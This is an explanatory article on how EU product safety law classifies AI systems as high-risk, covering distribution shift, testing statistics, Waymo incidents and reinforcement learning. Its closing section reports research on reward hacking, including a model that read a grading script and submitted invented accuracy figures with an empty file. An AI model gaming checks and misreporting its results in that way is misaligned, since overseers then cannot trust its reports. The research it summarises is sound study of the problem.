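# Criteria for classifying AI systems as high-risk in product safety regulation

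## What it means to classify a product as high-risk

Product safety law sets the conditions a product must meet before a company may sell it, and lets public authorities act when a product already on sale turns out to be dangerous. In the European Union, it covers products such as toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Duties vary widely by product, so a company that makes desk lamps can check its own work, while one that makes pacemakers must bring in an outside assessor. Classifying a product as high-risk means putting it in a group with stricter duties, and a high-risk AI system is one that a law places in such a group. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies a system as high-risk if it meets the tests of Article 6.

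Lawmakers wrote much of product safety law before products contained AI. According to the European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the older rules still apply to products with AI because they do not depend on any particular technology. But they often lack explicit provisions on AI, and lawmakers have had to decide which AI products need more than the ordinary rules.

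### How European product safety law works

Many EU product laws follow a common template, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). Lawmakers are meant to copy its model clauses into the law on a given product, but may depart from them where a sector needs something different. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own approval systems.

A law on this template states essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve. Machinery law, for example, requires that a fault in the software of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, set out how to achieve these results. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may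 also prove compliance by other means. The standards for AI are late, and the delay is one reason the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the manufacturer shows, before sale, that the product meets the requirements. The template offers eight such procedures, called modules A to H. They differ mainly in how much of the checking is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the work.

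| Module | Covers | Manufacturer's part | Notified body's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | Does all the checking | None |
| B | Design | Submits a design or specimen | Examines it and issues a certificate |
| C | Production, after B | Controls production | None in the basic form |
| D | Production, after B | Runs a quality system for production and final testing | Assesses the quality system |
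| E | Production, after B | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing only | Assesses the quality system |
| F | Production, after B | Makes products that match the approved type | Tests every product or a statistical sample |
| G | Design and production | Makes a product to the requirements | Verifies each individual product |
| H | Design and production | Runs a quality system for the whole process | Assesses the quality system |

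Several modules have variants that add or remove a check. Module A1, for instance, adds supervised tests on particular aspects of the product.

Lawmakers decide which modules are open to the manufacturers of a given product. The European Parliament and Council told them in the 2008 Decision to match the procedure to the type of product and to the nature and degree of its risks, and to avoid modules too burdensome for those risks. Module A therefore suits products that pose little risk and are simple to design and make. Low risk limits the harm a mistake can do, and simplicity makes the manufacturer's own checks likely to catch it. AI can make a product complex without making it high-risk. For example, a voice-controlled lamp still poses little risk, even though its speech recognition is complex.

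The people who know how to test a new and complicated product often work for its manufacturer. Lawmakers may therefore allow an accredited in-house laboratory to do the testing, instead of requiring an outside body to do it, provided that the laboratory is independent of the design, production and sales departments. The same difficulty arises with AI, where the developer may be the only party with detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

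After a successful assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and the manufacturer remains responsible even if a notified body has issued a certificate.

National market surveillance authorities then take over, and can demand the technical documentation and act against dangerous products. Manufacturers who learn that a product poses a risk must tell the authorities and correct, withdraw or recall it. In 2019 Iceland used the EU's rapid alert system to warn other countries about a children's smartwatch with security so weak that strangers could track or contact the child wearing it. The watch was dangerous even without a malfunction, and the other countries learned of the problem only after the watch was on sale.

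### Risk, and the two jobs of classification

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a blade, a hot surface or a heavy moving arm. Risk, as the AI Act defines it, is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Combining the two takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Suppose one machine bruises a worker once in every 10,000 hours of use and another kills a worker once in every 10 million. The bruises are a thousand times as frequent, but whether they are the greater risk depends on how many bruises one considers as bad as a death.

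Performance figures for AI can mislead about risk. The European Commission described fruit-picking robots whose algorithms classified fruit with a success rate above 90 per cent. Gaps in their data could still cause a robot to make a poor decision that injures a person or an animal. The success rate does not measure how often such injuries would happen or how severe they would be.

Lawmakers write the classification rule by deciding which features of a whole category of products justify extra duties, given what the duties cost and what harm they would prevent. They can make the rule too broad or too narrow. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component (roughly, a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them) because they thought the old wording could cover more systems than the risk justified.

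To classify a product, a manufacturer only has to check whether it meets the test as written in the rule. A product that meets the test is high-risk even if its trial results are excellent. A worrying feature does not by itself make a product high-risk if the rule does not mention that feature. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether learning after sale makes AI more dangerous. A manufacturer may have to address that question in the product's risk assessment, but does not need to answer it to classify the product.

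In the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider states in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider classifies the system based on its intended purpose and that market surveillance authorities supervise.

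This gives the provider a good deal of control over the result and an incentive to describe the purpose narrowly. To counter this, the Commission's draft guidelines call for reading all the provider's materials together. If they present a system as useful for almost anything, its intended purpose will include high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service will not help if the marketing promotes them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

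### What changes once a system is in the class

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of the data used to train and test it, and write detailed technical documentation. The system must keep automatic logs, allow people to oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the system also have duties.

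One condition for classifying AI in a product as high-risk under the AI Act is that the product's own law already requires a third-party assessment. The Act builds on the risk classes in existing product laws, and the European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that much AI in regulated products, including many smart home appliances, will not be high-risk. Under medical device law, by contrast, a higher class can itself make a notified body's involvement compulsory. A product outside every high-risk class must still be safe, and its manufacturer must still assess its risks.

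### Models that stay fixed and models that go on learning

Some AI follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, most AI systems at the time worked this way, and systems in use often combined written rules with learning.

The core of a learning system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. To train a model to tell apples from oranges, for example, developers can use many labelled examples, and the training software adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second (the validation set) to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the third (the test set) until the end to estimate how the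 finished model will perform on new data. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble the conditions of use.

Whether a model's parameters change after sale affects how well earlier testing predicts its behavior. If the manufacturer fixes, or "freezes", the parameters, customers use the same model that the developers tested, though it may still behave badly on an input nobody tried. If the model keeps learning, its parameters change with the data it receives, and two initially identical copies may come to behave differently in two homes. Many products fall between these cases because the model stays fixed between occasional software updates that replace it.

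Fixed models seem to have been the norm when lawmakers took up the question. In its 2020 report, the European Commission observed that "self-learning" mostly referred to learning during training, and that AI machines, especially in healthcare, normally stopped learning once training had succeeded. It was less clear whether consumer products kept learning. Apple's Face ID tracks small changes in its user's face, and robot vacuum cleaners map a home and remember an efficient route. But a vacuum cleaner can store a new map without changing its model's parameters, and a legal definition has to settle whether that counts as learning.

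### Where the list of worrying properties came from

Two official reviews, one European and one British, did much to establish which properties of AI deserve attention in product safety. The European Commission's February 2020 report discussed autonomy, data dependency and opacity, among other features.

The Commission calls a product autonomous if it perceives its surroundings and acts without following a predetermined set of instructions, though its goal and design still constrain it. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks before sale, so if nobody can fully determine its outcomes in advance, the assessment may stop matching what the product does. The Commission suggested a new assessment for products that undergo important changes during their lifetime. It presented the mismatch as a future problem, because autonomous products at the time did not yet perform tasks their developers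 had not foreseen.

Data dependency means that a system's decisions are only as good as its data. An object detection system may work less well in poor light, so its designers should include data from tests in both typical and poorly lit surroundings. Opacity means that people cannot easily trace how a system reached a decision. This is a particular problem after an accident, when investigators need to find out what went wrong and who was responsible.

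The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, a consultancy, wrote the British review, *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021). The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards commissioned it and published it in May 2022. The researchers drew on existing literature, a workshop and interviews with 48 people from industry, government, universities, consumer groups and testing bodies. They arrived at a similar list of characteristics: data needs, opacity, autonomy and "mutability", meaning a product's ability to learn and change over time. They argued that these characteristics can lead to errors, which can cause harm. For example, a product might fail to adapt to an environment unlike the one in which its developers trained and tested it, a problem known as distribution shift.

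The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services found very little actual harm. Many of the risks were theoretical, and several industry interviewees had not seen their products change extensively after sale. The Centre offered three likely reasons for finding so little harm: many consumer sectors had barely begun to use AI, manufacturers were already taking safety into account, and it was hard to establish what part AI had played when something went wrong. If the last reason is right, the small number of known accidents is weak evidence of safety, because AI's role in some accidents would go unrecognised. The study also excluded vehicles and covered consumer goods as they stood in 2021. In a later update, the Centre described increasingly complex applications and a growing body of research on potential risks. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety*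 (2025) describes rapidly accelerating demand for AI-driven consumer products.

None of the properties on these lists is harmful in itself. A model that keeps learning which songs a driver likes will not hurt anyone, while a gas burner with a simple, fixed controller can kill people. The properties plausibly matter for safety because each gives a reason to doubt the usual evidence that a product is safe. Tests before sale are less informative if the product will be used in conditions unlike those of the tests. A notified body's certificate for an approved type is weaker evidence once the products in use have changed their behaviour through learning. Recalls and corrections depend on somebody noticing the fault, which may not happen if a system fails without any visible sign. If this explanation is correct, these properties should count most where a failure could do serious harm and the manufacturer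 has no other good evidence of safety. Learning or autonomy alone would then be a poor measure of risk.

### From the White Paper to the 2026 amendments

- **19 February 2020.** The Commission published its White Paper on AI, which proposed to pick out high-risk applications by sector and use, together with the report on safety and liability. More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, as the European Commission later recorded in its impact assessment.
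- **21 April 2021.** The Commission proposed the AI Act and, on the same day, a new regulation on machinery.
- **14 June 2023.** The Parliament and Council signed the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230.
- **13 June 2024.** They signed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.
- **8 July 2026.** They signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends both laws and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, where the original date was 2 August 2026.

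## Judging whether behaviour in unfamiliar conditions can be predicted

To assess a product before sale, a manufacturer has to predict how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Two of the concerns behind the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) were that manufacturers might be unable to assess machine learning fully before sale, and that software updates can change a machine's behaviour afterwards.

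### How a system can pass its tests and then fail

Training gives a model a rule inferred from examples. Many rules can fit the same examples, and training settles on one that works well on them, whether or not the developers intended it. Suppose developers train a model to tell apples from oranges, using photographs of apples on a wooden table and oranges on a white plate. The model can then label every photograph correctly from the background alone. If the test photographs come from the same collection, as they often do, the model will pass the test too, but it may label an apple on a white plate an orange. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, because it works only because of an accident in how the developers gathered their data.

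Moving the apple to the plate is a small distribution shift, a mismatch between training and use. In real products, the cause may be a new camera lens, a wet floor, a different group of patients or a change of season. Many shifts are harmless, but the harmful ones change something that the model's rule depends on. Developers often cannot tell in advance what that is, because the rule is encoded in a great many parameters rather than written down. A simple classifier will also give an answer to almost any input. One trained only on apples and oranges will label a tennis ball as one or the other, perhaps with a high confidence score.

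Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical record software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model gave a stay with sepsis a higher score than one without 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic's own figures ranged from 76 to 83 per cent. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

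Distribution shift probably explains only part of that gap, since Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Epic also made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders are an example of a shortcut. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the orders can score well on old records and still give the doctor little warning.

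### What conventional software gives an assessor to check

Engineers can usually specify what a conventional safety program should do before they write it. The specification for a metal press might require the controller to cut the power within 50 milliseconds if anything interrupts the light beam in front of the tool. A reviewer can read the code, follow each path from input to output and test the values at which the behaviour should change. For small programs, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the code meets the specification. Unforeseen conditions, such as sunlight blinding the beam sensor, can still cause trouble, but the reviewer can work out from the code what the controller will do when the signal goes missing.

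Nobody can write an exact specification for recognising a person, so training examples have to take its place, and these include only some of the possible clothes, postures and lighting. An assessor can test the system on more examples, but usually cannot tell from its parameters how it will respond to an example they haven't tried.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, compares driverless cars with ordinary car parts. Engineers can define the conditions in which an airbag must work and recreate them in a laboratory. They measure how fast it inflates over a range of temperatures and then crash whole cars in several configurations. Traffic conditions are too varied to define and recreate in this way, so developers also test driverless cars on public roads.

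When testing is the only evidence, conventional software has no advantage over a learned system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that life-critical software of any kind would need an impractically large amount of testing before statistics could establish its reliability. For conventional software, evidence from specifications and code review can make up for the missing test hours. Assessors have less of that evidence for a learned system, so they have to rely more on tests.

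### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

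The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Doctors use the same result in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate above 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

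Failure rates for machines that run continuously are measured per hour rather than per trial. Industrial standards require very low failure rates for the most critical safety functions, typically on the order of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing that a machine does better than this takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one machine about 3,400 years, or a fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night about four months.

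Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. The table compares these cases, and its road figures are based on Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 100 test cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
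|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | Depends on the trial |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years for one machine, four months for 10,000 |
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | About two months |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |

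These figures are minimums because they assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. Measuring the failure rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

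The table also shows why severity matters when testing is the main evidence. A developer can plausibly run enough tests to support a claim about common injuries. Deaths are about 70 times rarer, so a claim about them requires much more testing, and the safer the product, the longer the test has to be.

Testers need less testing if they already have good reason to think the system is reliable. Conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method that several groups have applied to driverless cars, combines such prior beliefs with test results and takes the most pessimistic answer that fits both. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that this could make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. For a learned system, though, testers can't get that prior confidence from reading the code.

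### When test hours stop counting

The 3/*p* calculation assumes that the test conditions match those of use, the trials are independent, and the system stays the same. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), models with a constant failure rate, such as RAND's, may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Changes to the vehicle or the conditions will affect how often it fails.

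The 10,000 machines in the example accumulate hours quickly, but four months of testing from May to August will include no snow. Similarly, 3,000 frames from a single video are not 3,000 independent trials, because a system that misreads the first frame will probably misread the next. Failures across a large fleet are not independent either, because every machine runs the same software and one unusual event can make many of them fail at once.

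On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and put traffic lights out of action. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. Some of them stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

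Waymo had already programmed these cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they are making the safest choice, and Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo received more of these requests than it could handle. The company instructed its cars to pull over and later updated the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts.

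Testing one car at one dark traffic light would have given little warning of this failure. The unfamiliar conditions were the number of lights dark at once and the mobile phone network failure described in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Someone could have predicted the problem by asking what happens when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. In that respect, the failure had less to do with learning than with the design of the whole service, so a property-based rule that covered only the model would have missed it.

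The third assumption, that the system stays the same, fails with every software update. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because some of its cars stopped for school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, as US drivers must, but then drove on while children might still have been crossing. In its filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo traced the problem to an update released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it could calculate that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was in the way, and move the car off.

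The new prediction method and the old feature caused the fault together. Waymo's cars had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but they had driven nearly all of those miles with earlier versions of the software. The first known incident took place on 22 September, about a week after the update reached most of the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, reasoning that other incidents were likely because the cars were driving two million miles a week. Waymo has since linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, and no collisions. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

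The case shows how little of a long safety record may carry over to the next software version. At two million miles a week, the August release had perhaps 15 million miles behind it when its replacement began to arrive in November. Even without a single failure of this kind, those miles could only have shown a rate below 20 per 100 million miles. To rule out a death rate above that of human drivers, the release would have had to stay in service for about two and a half years at that pace. The case does not show that learning was to blame, because Waymo did not state in the filing whether the changed prediction method was learned, and an update to conventional software can also break a working feature.

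Researchers disagree about how much evidence from before a change a developer may keep. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* argues that for machine-learning components, data from earlier versions will probably be of no use, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show that the new one behaves like the old. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* describes a way to keep some of this evidence by stating what is known about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves to a new area. If there is good reason to believe that the car is no less safe there, its earlier record raises confidence in its safety in the new area, though further miles in the old area eventually add little. The method does not yet cover software updates.

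Both methods depend on the belief that the change has not made things worse. For a new city with similar roads, a developer can support that belief with maps, traffic data and a trial period. For a new model the support is weaker, and in the school bus recall the belief would have been wrong. The strict view therefore seems the better starting point for updates that change a learned component, though it would be excessive for cosmetic updates, such as a change to a menu's colour.

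### Whether limits, detection and monitoring are enough

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that they do not need to predict behaviour in all conditions if they can keep the product within conditions they have tested, detect when it leaves them, and monitor products in use closely enough to catch problems they missed.

Restricting the conditions of use is the most straightforward of these measures. A warehouse robot may be limited to working indoors, on a flat floor, in good light. A driverless taxi may be limited to a mapped service area and kept off certain kinds of road. Tests then only have to establish how the system behaves under those conditions, rather than anywhere. This works only if something enforces the restriction, since users can ignore a manual that forbids using a garden robot in the rain.

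Out-of-distribution detection is a check, often a separate model, that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. If the input does not, the product slows down, stops or calls for help. The detector is usually a learned component too, and can miss some unfamiliar inputs. Detection also helps only if the product's response is safe. In San Francisco, many cars recognised that they needed confirmation, but problems began because the answers came too slowly.

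Even when remote staff answer promptly, the answer may be wrong. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

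The best evidence for the manufacturers' reply is the crash record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Operators of driverless cars have to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read each incident description and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 68 per cent (95% confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). The judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, but earlier studies using other methods reached similar results.

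The record has since grown fivefold. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. That is about 3 serious-injury or fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

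Waymo's figures for individual cities are more direct evidence about unfamiliar conditions. In its five cities, the cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers varied much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The cars' safety therefore seems to have carried over well from one large American city to the next. Early results from a new city can still mislead. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but they had so little mileage that the figure was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though the two figures measure different kinds of crash.

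This is strong evidence of low average risk where the cars drive, but weaker evidence that their behaviour is predictable elsewhere. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo pools data from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few miles. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes a single unchanging system and no deaths. Waymo itself considers the mileage too small to compare death rates. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They add that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

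A further difficulty is that manufacturers must classify and assess a product before sale, while a fleet record builds up only afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one way around this, called confidence bootstrapping. A company puts a few vehicles on the road, uses their safe operation to justify a limited claim about the near future, and expands in stages as the evidence grows. This suits a company like Waymo, which owns its cars, monitors them constantly and could update every affected vehicle within two weeks. It is less useful to a manufacturer that sells woodworking machines to hundreds of workshops and may never hear how they behave there.

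### What an assessor could ask for

No single test settles whether a system has this property, but an assessor can get a long way by asking the manufacturer for the following:

1. A description of the permitted operating conditions that is precise enough to test, with light levels, weather, surfaces, the people nearby and any network connection the product needs. The manufacturer should also show what keeps the product within them.
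2. Test results from places, seasons and equipment that played no part in the training data, with each group reported separately. An average can hide a system that works badly in the dark.
3. Tests designed to expose shortcuts, in which the developers change something that should not matter, such as the background, and check that the output stays the same.
4. The number of independent trials or hours, the number of failures, and the failure rate these can support. A manufacturer with 10,000 failure-free hours can claim a rate below about one in 3,300 hours, and no better.
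5. Evidence of what the product does outside its permitted conditions, including how often it fails to detect that it has left them, and what happens if many products need help at once.
6. For each update, a list of what changed, which older evidence the manufacturer still relies on, and why that evidence still applies.

If a serious injury is possible and testing cannot show that the failure rate is anywhere near acceptable, the manufacturer needs some protection that does not depend on the learned component. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. It could be built without machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. If such a protection works in every condition the product may meet, the assessor can tolerate considerable uncertainty about the model. A camera that sorts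 fruit behind a locked guard can misclassify an unfamiliar variety without hurting anyone. If the same camera controls when a robot arm may move near a worker, and nothing else would stop the arm, an assessor should treat unpredictable behaviour as a reason for stricter duties until the manufacturer has shown otherwise.

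## Judging the risks of learning by trial and error and of learning after sale

Lists of worrying properties often put reinforcement learning next to learning after sale, and the two are easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards, and developers can finish it before sale. Learning after sale means that a product keeps learning while its owner uses it, whatever method its developers used. A walking robot may learn its gait through months of trial and error in simulation and never change again. A phone that adapts to its owner's face keeps learning, but it doesn't need reinforcement learning to do so.

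### How reinforcement learning works

Developers who use supervised learning train a model on labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they supply a score instead of labels, and the system, called an agent, has to find out which actions earn it. At each step *t*, the agent is in a state, which for a robot might be its position, speed and load. It takes an action, such as turning left, receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ, and ends up in a new state. Its policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy is usually a model, and training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

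Training aims for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …] = E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ]

E stands for the average over all chance outcomes while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 per second, a reward one minute away counts for 55 per cent of its value and one five minutes away for 5 per cent.

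An agent cannot predict the reward for an action until it has tried something similar, so it has to explore as well as repeat what has worked. Some of this exploration would be dangerous on a real factory floor, so developers do much of the training in simulation or block certain actions, which *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as constrained or shielded exploration. If exploration stops before sale, customers are not exposed to its dangers.

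### A warehouse robot with an incomplete reward

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every second it takes. It can drive through an aisle where people work, which takes 20 seconds, or go around, which takes 30. The trips are short enough to ignore discounting. The aisle earns 80 points and the detour 70, so training will steer the robot into the aisle. The designers wanted fast deliveries without injuries, but the reward includes no penalty for hitting somebody, even if that happens on one aisle trip in 1,000.

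The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for collisions, but the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points before the detour becomes the better choice. A penalty of 1,000 points is ten times the reward for a delivery, but averaged over 1,000 trips it lowers the aisle's score by only 1 point per trip, to 79, which is still higher than the detour's 70. Even with a large enough penalty, the robot has to have collisions in training to learn from them. If it makes 500 practice trips through the aisle, there is a 61 per cent chance that it never hits anyone and so never receives the penalty.

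Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. A robot can do this without malfunctioning, since it may be performing very well by the only measure it has.

A sequence of actions can also cause harm even if each action is harmless on its own. Putting down an empty pallet and driving away are both harmless, but doing so in a walkway to save a few seconds may cause somebody to trip five minutes later. An assessor who tested the two actions separately would find nothing wrong. Even if the system received a penalty for the fall, a discount factor of 0.99 per second would reduce the penalty's weight by 95 per cent over those five minutes.

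### Four choices that designers make

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) traces the risks of reinforcement learning to four design choices. Most of its examples come from driving.

| Choice | What designers decide | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | How far ahead the agent plans | With a short horizon, a car may slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. With a very long one, it may crawl along to save fuel and provoke other drivers. |
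| Defining rewards | What earns points | An agent rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may go around the maze instead of through it. |
| Pruning information | What the agent can observe and do | A car may keep a standard distance from everyone but miss the signs that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. |
| Training multiple agents | Whether agents learn alongside one another | Agents may react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. |

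Some of the consequences that worry Gilbert and colleagues, such as authorities redesigning roads to suit one company's sensors, lie outside product safety law. Their more useful point for an assessor is that much of the risk arises when designers specify the task, before the system has produced any output to test. The assessor should therefore see the reward function and the list of what the agent can observe, along with the test results. Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers record these choices and the reasons for them in a "Reward Report" and keep it up to date.

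They also describe a check called ablation, in which designers remove parts of the reward one at a time and see how the behaviour changes. The warehouse robot would take the aisle with or without the 1,000-point penalty, which would show the designers that the penalty was too small to protect anyone.

### How often current models exploit their rewards

Most of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from language models working as agents on software tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's o3 and other models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and concluded that the problem was not confined to one model or developer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces one of METR's experiments, in which the model exploited the scoring in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not reward hack" to the instructions lowered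 the figure only to 70 per cent.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. Reading a script and writing a file are ordinary steps in such work, and only the whole sequence amounted to cheating.

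The table gives Thaman's results for five of the models. The hard versions of the tasks took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Role of reinforcement learning in later training | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One part among several | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly supervised training | 0.6% | 3.9% |
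| GPT-4o | One part among several | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | Dominant | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Dominant | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and the data from the first stage of training. But they differ in everything that came afterwards, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, accepts the comparison as suggestive but warns against pooling rates from different tests. The exploit rate also depends heavily on the opportunity to cheat. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

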